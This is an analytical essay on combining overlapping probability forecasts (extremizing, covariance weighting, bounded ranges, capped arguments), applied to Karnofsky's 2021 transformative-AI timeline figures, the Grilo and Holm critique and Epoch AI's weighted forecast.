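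People usually describe extremizing as pushing an average forecast away from 50%. If two forecasters share a 20% prior and their forecasts average 40%, that would push the average down to 31%, even though both found evidence in favour of the event. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* instead recommends pushing away from the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* similarly describes the right direction as directly away from the prior. For an event as unusual as transformative AI, the choice between 50% and the base rate could reverse the direction of the correction.

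Satopää and colleagues worked out how large the push should be in an idealised case. They imagine a pool of information that would settle the question completely, with a prior of 50%. Each of n forecasters uses a fraction δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The auditor converts each probability into a position on a bell curve (its probit score), averages the scores, multiplies by α and converts back. The best multiplier is

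α = γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / [1 + (n − 1)λ]

The formula for γ has the same form as the one for the effective number of sources, but with shared information in place of correlated errors. Here is the result for four forecasters who all say 60% and each use a tenth of the pool.

| Information any two forecasters share | γ | α | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 1 | 60% |
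| Half | 1.6 | 1.7 | 66% |
| None | 4 | 4.9 | 89% |

Sharing half their information removes most of the benefit of having four forecasters.

Satopää and his co-authors tested their method on forecasts of 123 political events by 44 superforecasters. They scored each method by its average squared error, so lower is better. Simple averaging scored 0.132, averaging log odds scored 0.128 and their method scored 0.123, a small improvement. They also note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because team members are well informed and share what they know.

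Their method estimates the overlap in information from the forecasts alone, treating similar forecasts as a sign that they share information. This is reasonable with about 24 forecasts per question and more than a hundred questions on which to check the results. With a few forecasts of one event, similarity might equally mean that separate evidence points the same way.

Later evidence suggests that making the average more extreme by a fixed amount is risky. In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing*, the best method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and did so much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that α gives the user an extra number to choose. Weather services and tournament organisers can choose it by checking which value worked best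 on past questions. Forecasters of transformative AI have no past cases to check, so they should probably leave α at 1 unless they can name the information that each forecaster has and the others lack.

### Weighting dates by their errors

For dates, an auditor can give more weight to the forecasts with smaller errors and take account of how those errors move together. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces this approach to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who considered pairs of forecasts. If the forecasts have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, with a correlation of r between the errors, the best weight for the first is

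w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets the rest. The formula assumes that neither forecast is biased. If the two errors are the same size, each forecast gets half the weight whatever the correlation, which then affects only the uncertainty of the combined date. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* warns that ignoring positive correlation can make the range around a combined forecast much too narrow.

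Combining forecasts of unequal quality gives stranger results. The table combines a forecast of 2050 (typical error 10 years) with one of 2070 (typical error 20 years).

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the 2070 forecast | Combined date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2054 | 8.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2050 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 2043 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 2039 | 7.4 years |
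| 1 | −1 | 2030 | 0 years |

At high correlations, the weaker forecast gets a negative weight and the combined date is earlier than both forecasts. With a correlation of 1, for example, the two forecasts always miss in the same direction and the second always misses by twice as much. If the first gives 2050 and the second gives 2070, the first must be 20 years too late and the second 40, so the true date is 2030.

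The weaker forecast's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.5 here. Beyond that point, assuming more correlation makes the combined forecast look more precise. Lista therefore warns that setting an unknown correlation to 1 is not a conservative choice. In the example, it would combine two uncertain dates into one with zero error.

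Winkler's 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* extended this kind of reasoning from single estimates to whole probability distributions, and found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. Anyone who has only guessed the correlation should therefore be wary of an answer that would change with a slightly different guess.

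A common safeguard is to forbid negative weights. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), this has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated correlations. In the example, the auditor would use only the 2050 forecast at any correlation above 0.5, with an error of 10 years. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that negative weights can cancel errors that forecasts share, but they can also be unstable, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the correlations.

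Covariance weighting works best for quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as inflation. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive also often have a long tail of late dates, and some include a chance that it never arrives. A forecast that includes this chance has no average date, so an auditor would have to apply the method to the dates assuming AI arrives, and combine the chances of arrival separately.

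### Reporting a range when the correlation is unknown

If an auditor can't defend one estimate of the overlap, Levy and Razin offer a way to calculate a range. The auditor first combines the forecasts as if they were independent, then chooses a number a that limits how far the truth might depart from independence. For any combination of evidence and outcome, the true probability may be at most a times, and at least 1/a times, what independence would imply. For a yes-or-no question, the combined odds must then lie between

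independent odds / a² and independent odds × a²

In the example with a 20% prior and two forecasts of 40%, assuming independence gives a combined forecast of 64%. Setting a to 1.63 gives a range from 40% to 83%. The bottom of the range is the combined forecast when both forecasters have the same evidence. The top allows for dependence that makes two pieces of evidence stronger together than apart, as in the second version of the card example. An auditor who is confident that the only dependence comes from duplicated evidence can report a range from 40% to 64%.

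The method can fail badly when there are many forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters start at 20% and each reach 40%. Combining their forecasts as if they were independent gives 99.98%, and if the allowance *a* stays at 1.63, the bottom of the range is 99.94%. If all ten saw the same evidence, the right answer is 40%, and *a* would have to be about 83 for the range to include it. An auditor who keeps the same allowance while adding forecasts will end up ignoring correlation in practice. Levy and Razin prove that the whole range converges to the independent answer if that answer approaches certainty faster than the allowance grows.

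One example is the credit ratings of bundled mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The rating agency Moody's acknowledged that it could not measure how correlated defaults were because it lacked meaningful data on them. Analysts ran many scenarios, but these typically allowed only modest correlation.

Another of their examples comes from the 2016 US presidential election, which Hillary Clinton lost. Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight calculated that her chance of winning would have been 99.8% if polling errors in different states had been independent. His actual forecast allowed for correlated errors across states and was among the most cautious about a Clinton victory.

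A range is less convenient than a single probability, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the overlap. If a grantmaker would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it doesn't need to know the correlation.

### Capping the influence of each argument

In his 2014 essay, Karnofsky proposed a looser alternative to formulas. He contrasted two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of one chain of reasoning and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how uncertain it is, so a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

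Karnofsky's main reason was that a single bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up to be frozen after death rested on ten propositions, each given a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of them actually had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the conclusion would be completely wrong. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person can't rely on correcting for being drunk, because the same impaired mind makes the correction, so a firm limit on unusual arguments is safer.

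Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that the cap can hide things that matter. If a charity that promotes space settlement already has the highest mark for potential impact, learning that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone thought won't change its ranking. Karnofsky saw sequence thinking and cluster thinking as approximations to an ideal. He preferred the first for developing ideas and the second for choosing between actions, and he stressed that cluster thinking can lead to a good decision without producing a belief about how likely anything is. Someone who wants a probability therefore has to add a pooling rule.

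Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, attempted a formal version. Each model gives an estimate e with an uncertainty u, and the combined estimate is

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

so very uncertain models have almost no influence. This is covariance weighting with every correlation set to zero. When Cotton-Barratt raised the problem of models that aren't independent, Karnofsky agreed that his implicit assumption of independence "isn't right" and that it exaggerated how much each extra model adds. He later added a note to the supplement saying that the formula requires uncorrelated models, with a link to a commenter's formula for correlated ones.

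The same problem affects the informal version. Suppose someone with a 20% prior hears four arguments for a claim and caps the likelihood ratio of each at 2. If all four reach the cap, the odds rise sixteenfold and the probability reaches 80%. But if all four depend on the same premise and add nothing beyond it, the cap should apply to them together, so the odds should only double, which gives 33%.

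Cluster thinking can still be useful if the forecaster first groups the arguments by their premises and then applies the cap to each group. In AI forecasting, all arguments that depend on Cotra's training requirement would share one cap. Like the other methods, finding the groups requires tracing each forecast's inputs.

### Which method fits which overlap

The forecasts in each row must be about the same event, or the auditor must convert them first.

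| How the forecasts overlap | Method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| They use the same documented inputs | Build one model with each shared input in it once | An omission affects the whole result |
| One is calculated from another | Keep the original and leave out the copy | Discarding new information in the copy |
| They are rival models of one quantity | Average the probabilities, dividing the weight among near-copies | Treating agreement as extra evidence |
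| They have the same information and differ through judgement | Average the log odds without extremizing | Losing information that only one forecaster had |
| They share a prior but have separate evidence | Multiply the odds and remove the extra copies of the prior | Using the wrong prior |
| They share part of their evidence, and the auditor can identify it | Multiply the likelihood ratios, counting the shared part once | Misjudging the size of the shared part |
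| Many forecasters have different information and a record on similar questions | Extremize away from the base rate | Pushing too far or in the wrong direction |
| They are dates with well-measured errors and correlations | Weight by covariance, usually without negative weights | False precision from a guessed correlation |
| They are informal arguments that depend on a common premise | Cap the influence of the premise | Missing a premise that nobody stated |
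| Nobody can estimate the overlap | Report a range | Allowing too little correlation when there are many forecasts |

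## The 2021 forecasts combined under different assumptions about overlap

The figures Karnofsky published in 2021 can give from a 43% to a 97% chance of advanced AI by 2100, depending on how a reader combines them. The inputs are 70% from the survey, 80% from the biological anchors and 20% from the semi-informative prior. They exclude the 30% chance of explosive growth because Davidson calculated it mostly from these three forecasts.

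The combined forecasts must also be about the same event. The natural choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI) as Davidson defines it. The survey's event also required physical work, so its 70% may be too low for AGI. The biological anchors forecast is about when the required computing becomes affordable, and AGI might come later, so its 80% may be too high. Nobody has measured how much either difference changes the probability, so the calculations below use the published figures.

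### Averaging the three forecasts

The simple average is

(0.70 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.567

In odds, the three forecasts are 2.33, 4 and 0.25 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives

(2.33 × 4 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 1.33

which is also a probability of 57%. Removing one forecast at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Forecast left out | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
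| None | 57% | 57% |
| Expert survey | 50% | 50% |
| Biological anchors | 45% | 43% |
| Semi-informative prior | 75% | 75% |

The prior has the most influence on the equally weighted average because its figure is furthest from the others, even though it uses the least information about AI. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement. The weights in Davidson's growth appendix (0.70 for the biological anchors and 0.15 for each of the others) give an average of 69.5%, close to Karnofsky's two thirds.

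The prior shares computing figures with the biological anchors, but this hardly affects the simple average. Replacing the prior with the version that counts only calendar years, which gives about 16% by 2100, lowers the average from 57% to 55%. The wording of the survey matters more. The question about occupations implies roughly 37% by 2100, if we draw a straight line between Davidson's reading of it for 2080 and the 50% date of 2138. Using the midpoint of the forecasts from the two questions, about 54%, lowers the average to 51%.

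The forecasters' own ranges matter even more. Davidson's low and high estimates for 2100 are 5% and 35%, and Cotra thought anything from about 60% to 90% could be reasonable. The average is 45% with both low figures and 65% with both high figures.

### Using the 20% as a starting point

To update from Davidson's 20%, we have to know what the survey and the biological anchors already include. Suppose first that the researchers and Cotra also started from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Moving from there to 70% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.33 / 0.25, or 9.3, and moving to 80% takes 4 / 0.25, or 16. If their evidence was separate, the combined odds are

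0.25 × 9.33 × 16 = 37.3

which is a probability of 97%. If they had exactly the same evidence and differed only in how they read it, we should count one update instead of two. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 12.2, so the odds are 0.25 × 12.2, or 3.06, and the probability is 75%.

Suppose instead that both forecasts started from 50%. Their likelihood ratios are then only 2.33 and 4, with a geometric mean of 3.06. If their evidence is separate, the combined odds are 0.25 × 2.33 × 4, or 2.33, and if it is identical, they are 0.25 × 3.06, or 0.76. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of the evidence is shared and the geometric mean is raised to the power 1.5.

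| Where the researchers and Cotra started | Separate evidence | Half shared | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 91% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 57% | 43% |

Changing the starting point moves the answer by 27 to 34 points, while treating the evidence as identical rather than separate moves it by 22 to 27. An auditor who examined only the overlap would therefore miss the larger source of disagreement.

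The bottom row is hard to defend. It multiplies the odds from the survey and the biological anchors by Davidson's low odds of 1 to 4, as if the first two came from people who had no opinion beforehand. But the surveyed researchers gave their overall opinions, and Cotra's 80% was her best guess after considering her model's weaknesses. The researchers and Cotra presumably already allowed for the fact that ambitious technologies often take a very long time, so multiplying by Davidson's odds counts that reason for doubt again.

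The top left corner has a different problem. The researchers and Cotra had watched the same progress in computing, so their evidence was not separate. Strangely, a lower prior also raises the answer. If the evidence is separate, Davidson's low estimate of 5% gives 99%, and his high estimate of 35% gives 95%. This happens because the method assumes that both forecasters started from the prior, so a lower prior means they must have found stronger evidence. If the evidence is identical, the prior cancels out and the answer is 75%.

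Davidson's advice is more cautious than multiplying. In an appendix, he suggests that people who trust the expert surveys or Cotra's report should move their probabilities towards the ones given there, and further the more they trust them. This amounts to a weighted average, so someone who follows it will never go above 80%. It suits forecasts that already include most of what the forecasters believed.

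The most defensible range is therefore 57% to 75%. The lower figure treats the three as competing estimates with equal weight, and the upper figure leaves out the prior on the grounds that the other two already contain something like it. Karnofsky's two thirds lies in between. A higher figure could be justified if the researchers knew things that Cotra didn't. If a fifth of the evidence was separate, the 75% would become 83%. But the survey's figure depends so much on the wording of its question that relying on it for an answer above both forecasts seems unwise.

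### Adding the growth curve

Roodman's curve uses none of the inputs that matter most to these three forecasts, so we can treat it as separate evidence and multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio. That ratio is hard to choose. A ratio of 3 means the long record of growth is three times as likely if advanced AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't.

| Probability before the growth record | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
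|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 43% | 53% | 70% |
| 57% | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| 97% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

A ratio of 3 would make growth history strong enough evidence to raise a probability from 57% to about 80%. That is far too much weight for a curve whose shape comes mostly from growth before 1900, and even a ratio of 1.5 seems generous.

The ratio could also be below 1. Based only on the long acceleration and the recent steady growth, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. A reader who gives more weight to the steady growth might choose a ratio of 1/1.5, which lowers 57% to 47%. Since reasonable people could choose a ratio on either side of 1, it makes sense to leave the total unchanged and report the results for other ratios as a sensitivity test.

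### The same calculation for 2036

The forecasts are closer together for 2036. Karnofsky read the survey as about 20%, Cotra's best guess was 18% (listed as "over 10%" in Karnofsky's table) and Davidson's was 8%. The simple average of the three is 15%, and averaging the log odds gives 14%. The simple average is 13% without the survey, 14% without Cotra's biological anchors and 19% without Davidson's prior. All of these averages fit Karnofsky's forecast of "more than 10%".

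Updating from the prior still gives very different answers. Assuming the researchers and Cotra started from 8%, the result is 39% if their evidence was separate and 19% if it was the same. Assuming they started from 50%, the results are 0.5% and 2%, respectively.

The last two figures show the problem with starting at 50%. Someone who starts at 50% for both 2036 and 2100 must believe that transformative AI has no chance of arriving in the 64 years between. A person with no strong opinion would start much lower for 2036, perhaps at 20%. From there, the survey's 20% is no evidence either way, Cotra's 18% is very slight evidence against, and the combined figure stays between 7% and 8%. Any audit that uses a starting probability should check it at two dates in this way.

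Recent economic data matter more over such a short period. Davidson discusses a study by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for signs of approaching explosive growth, such as changes in productivity, wages and the price of capital, in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests suggested no movement towards explosive growth. The other two suggested movement so slow that extending the trend would give explosive growth around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040, but did not significantly lower his probability for 2050 to 2100.

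So the growth record probably justifies a ratio slightly below 1 for 2036. A ratio of 1/1.5 would lower the 14% to 10%, while ratios of 1.5 and 3 would raise it to 20% and 34%. But Nordhaus tested for fast growth, and capable software could arrive well before growth changes, which is a reason to keep the ratio close to 1.

### The 2022 red-team exercise

Grilo and Holm (2022) tried a similar calculation in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written to find flaws in his forecast for a contest run by a training organisation. They used the same three reports, because those were the only ones behind his table that seemed to give probabilities for specific dates. For each report, they fitted a probability curve through its figures for 2036 and 2100, then combined the curves in several ways. Here are their results for one type of curve, the lognormal.

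| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | over 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Expert survey | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| Biological anchors | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Semi-informative prior | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Weighted average of the three curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Single curve from their weighted means and variances | 8% | 27% | 77% |

Grilo and Holm concluded that Karnofsky had read the reports accurately and that his numbers were consistent with them. They described the calculation as a sense check, but almost any forecast would have passed it, because their curves give figures for 2100 from 18% to 80%. Without the curves based only on the prior, the lowest figure is 69%, slightly above Karnofsky's 67%.

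Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 is above every fitted curve. Grilo and Holm judged it reasonable anyway, because the survey and the biological anchors themselves gave about 50% or more by 2060, and because the curves were less accurate between the two fitted years. Their published figures also match curves fitted to the calendar year (2036 or 2100) instead of the number of years from the present, which would explain the gap more specifically. Fitted that way, a lognormal curve is almost symmetrical, and it puts about 10% of the biological anchors' probability before 2022. Refitting the same points to years after 2022 gives 54% by 2060 for the biological anchors and 51% for the weighted average, which removes the disagreement with Karnofsky.

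### How the exercise weighted the reports

Grilo and Holm gave the biological anchors 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and the prior 5%. They weighted each curve by 1 divided by its variance, so a narrow curve counted for more than a wide one, and the weights don't reflect a judgment of the reports.

Each curve is fixed by two points, one in 2036 and one in 2100, so its width depends only on how much it rises between them. The biological anchors rise by 62 percentage points over that period, the survey by 44 and the prior by 10. The prior gets 5% of the weight because Davidson left most of his probability after 2100, which expresses uncertainty and doesn't show that his method is less reliable. Under the same rule, an overconfident forecaster could get more weight by drawing a narrower curve.

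Weighting by variance gives the most accurate average only if the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent. The single combined curve relies on independence even more, because its own variance is

1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²)

The combined variance is always smaller than the smallest of the three variances. In the table, the survey and the biological anchors together have 95% of the weight and give chances of 25% and 18% for transformative AI by 2036, yet the combined curve gives 8%. The curve is so narrow that it nearly rules out early dates to which both main sources give substantial probability.

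Allowing for overlap removes most of that narrowing. On their calendar-year scale, the biological anchors forecast has a typical error of about 36 years and the survey about 55. Combining them as if they were independent reduces the error to 30 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination still has an error of about 36 years, so adding the survey barely helps.

Their other type of curve, the loguniform, spreads probability almost evenly between an earliest and a latest year. Grilo and Holm combined these curves by keeping only the years that all three allowed. The biological anchors curve covers the narrowest range, so the result was the same as for that curve alone (18%, 41% and 80%), and the other two reports had no effect on it.

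### The missing weights

Grilo and Holm complained that Karnofsky never explained how he got from the reports to his own numbers, and they asked him to state the weight he gave each source, in figures or words. They also asked for a clearer definition of transformative AI. Six of the nine pieces linked in his table were Open Philanthropy analyses, and Grilo and Holm suggested considering more work from elsewhere.

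Karnofsky came closest to stating a weight in his summary of the biological anchors, where he called the model the best available method for making a best guess and said his own dates were similar to its dates. He thought the model was more likely to put transformative AI too late than too early, but he also preferred to err on the conservative side, which he connected with the burden-of-proof arguments. He therefore made one adjustment in each direction, but he didn't give the size of either.

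His published numbers can't settle the matter, because different weights produce the same forecast. The average is two thirds by 2100 if the prior gets 15% of the weight and the survey and the biological anchors split the rest equally, or if the prior gets 22%, the biological anchors 78% and the survey nothing. But the two averages would respond differently to new evidence. If someone found a mistake that lowered the biological anchors forecast from 80% to 60%, the first average would fall by about 8 points and the second by about 16.

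### What a reviewer should ask for

Epoch AI later published a combined forecast with stated weights. It averaged the probabilities of five models, including the biological anchors and the semi-informative prior, and got 54% by 2100. Separately, it averaged the log odds of five forecasts based on judgement, including Karnofsky's and a 2022 update by Cotra, and got 88%. Epoch AI explained that models start from rival assumptions, whereas each judgement already reflects many considerations. Keeping the two groups separate also avoids counting the models twice, since people may have formed their judgements by reading them.

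Eight staff members chose the weights, and they disagreed a lot: the biological anchors received from 14% to 83% of the weight among the models. Applying each person's weights to the same five models gives probabilities from about 33% to 69% by 2100. Epoch AI warns that its totals are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of combining. The judgements also still overlap somewhat, because Cotra's update still used her model and Karnofsky's dates resemble the model's. Those two judgements together have 29% of the weight.

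A reviewer can compare such combinations by checking whether each one specifies the event being predicted, the role and weight of each forecast, the inputs the forecasts share, and the result when each forecast is left out in turn.

| Check | Karnofsky | Grilo and Holm | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | Concedes that the events differ | Compare definitions but don't convert | Warns that the events differ |
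| Role of each forecast | Separates estimates from burden of proof | Treat all three as estimates | Separates models from judgements |
| Weights | None stated | 65%, 30% and 5%, from the curves' widths | Stated for every staff member |
| Shared inputs | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced, though it notes that judgements may draw on models |
| Each forecast removed | Not reported | Only the prior | Not reported |

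Tracing shared inputs takes the most work, and none of the three did it. Removing each forecast in turn takes a few minutes, and would have shown readers of Karnofsky's table that the result for 2100 depends mainly on whether the average includes Davidson's 20%. A reviewer should also ask for the totals under at least two assumptions about overlap. An author who can give only one total has probably built an assumption into the formula without stating it.

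### Replacing the 2021 numbers

The same procedure can be used in December 2026 with updated inputs. Some inputs will barely change. For example, six more years without AGI lower the probability of AGI by 2100 in the calendar version of Davidson's prior from 18% to 17%, before any allowance for AGI being impossible. The survey needs a newer version because researchers have since given earlier dates, and the computing model needs one because effective computing has grown much faster than Cotra assumed.

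A forecaster's new figure should replace the old one, because averaging both would count that forecaster twice. Epoch AI puts Cotra's 2022 update at 97% by 2100, compared with her earlier 80%. Replacing the 80% with 97% raises the simple average of the three forecasts from 57% to 62%, but it raises the average of log odds to 73%, because log odds are very sensitive to figures near certainty. When the two methods differ this much, the reader has to decide how far to trust the 97% forecast.

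An earlier deadline would also be more useful now, since many current forecasts put most of their probability well before 2100. For 2036, the calendar version of the prior has fallen to 2.6%, because only ten years are left. Recent forecasts are so far from that figure that the combined forecast will depend heavily on the weight given to the prior. The table of shared inputs needs redoing as well, because several newer forecasts depend on METR's measurements, which didn't exist when Karnofsky made his table.
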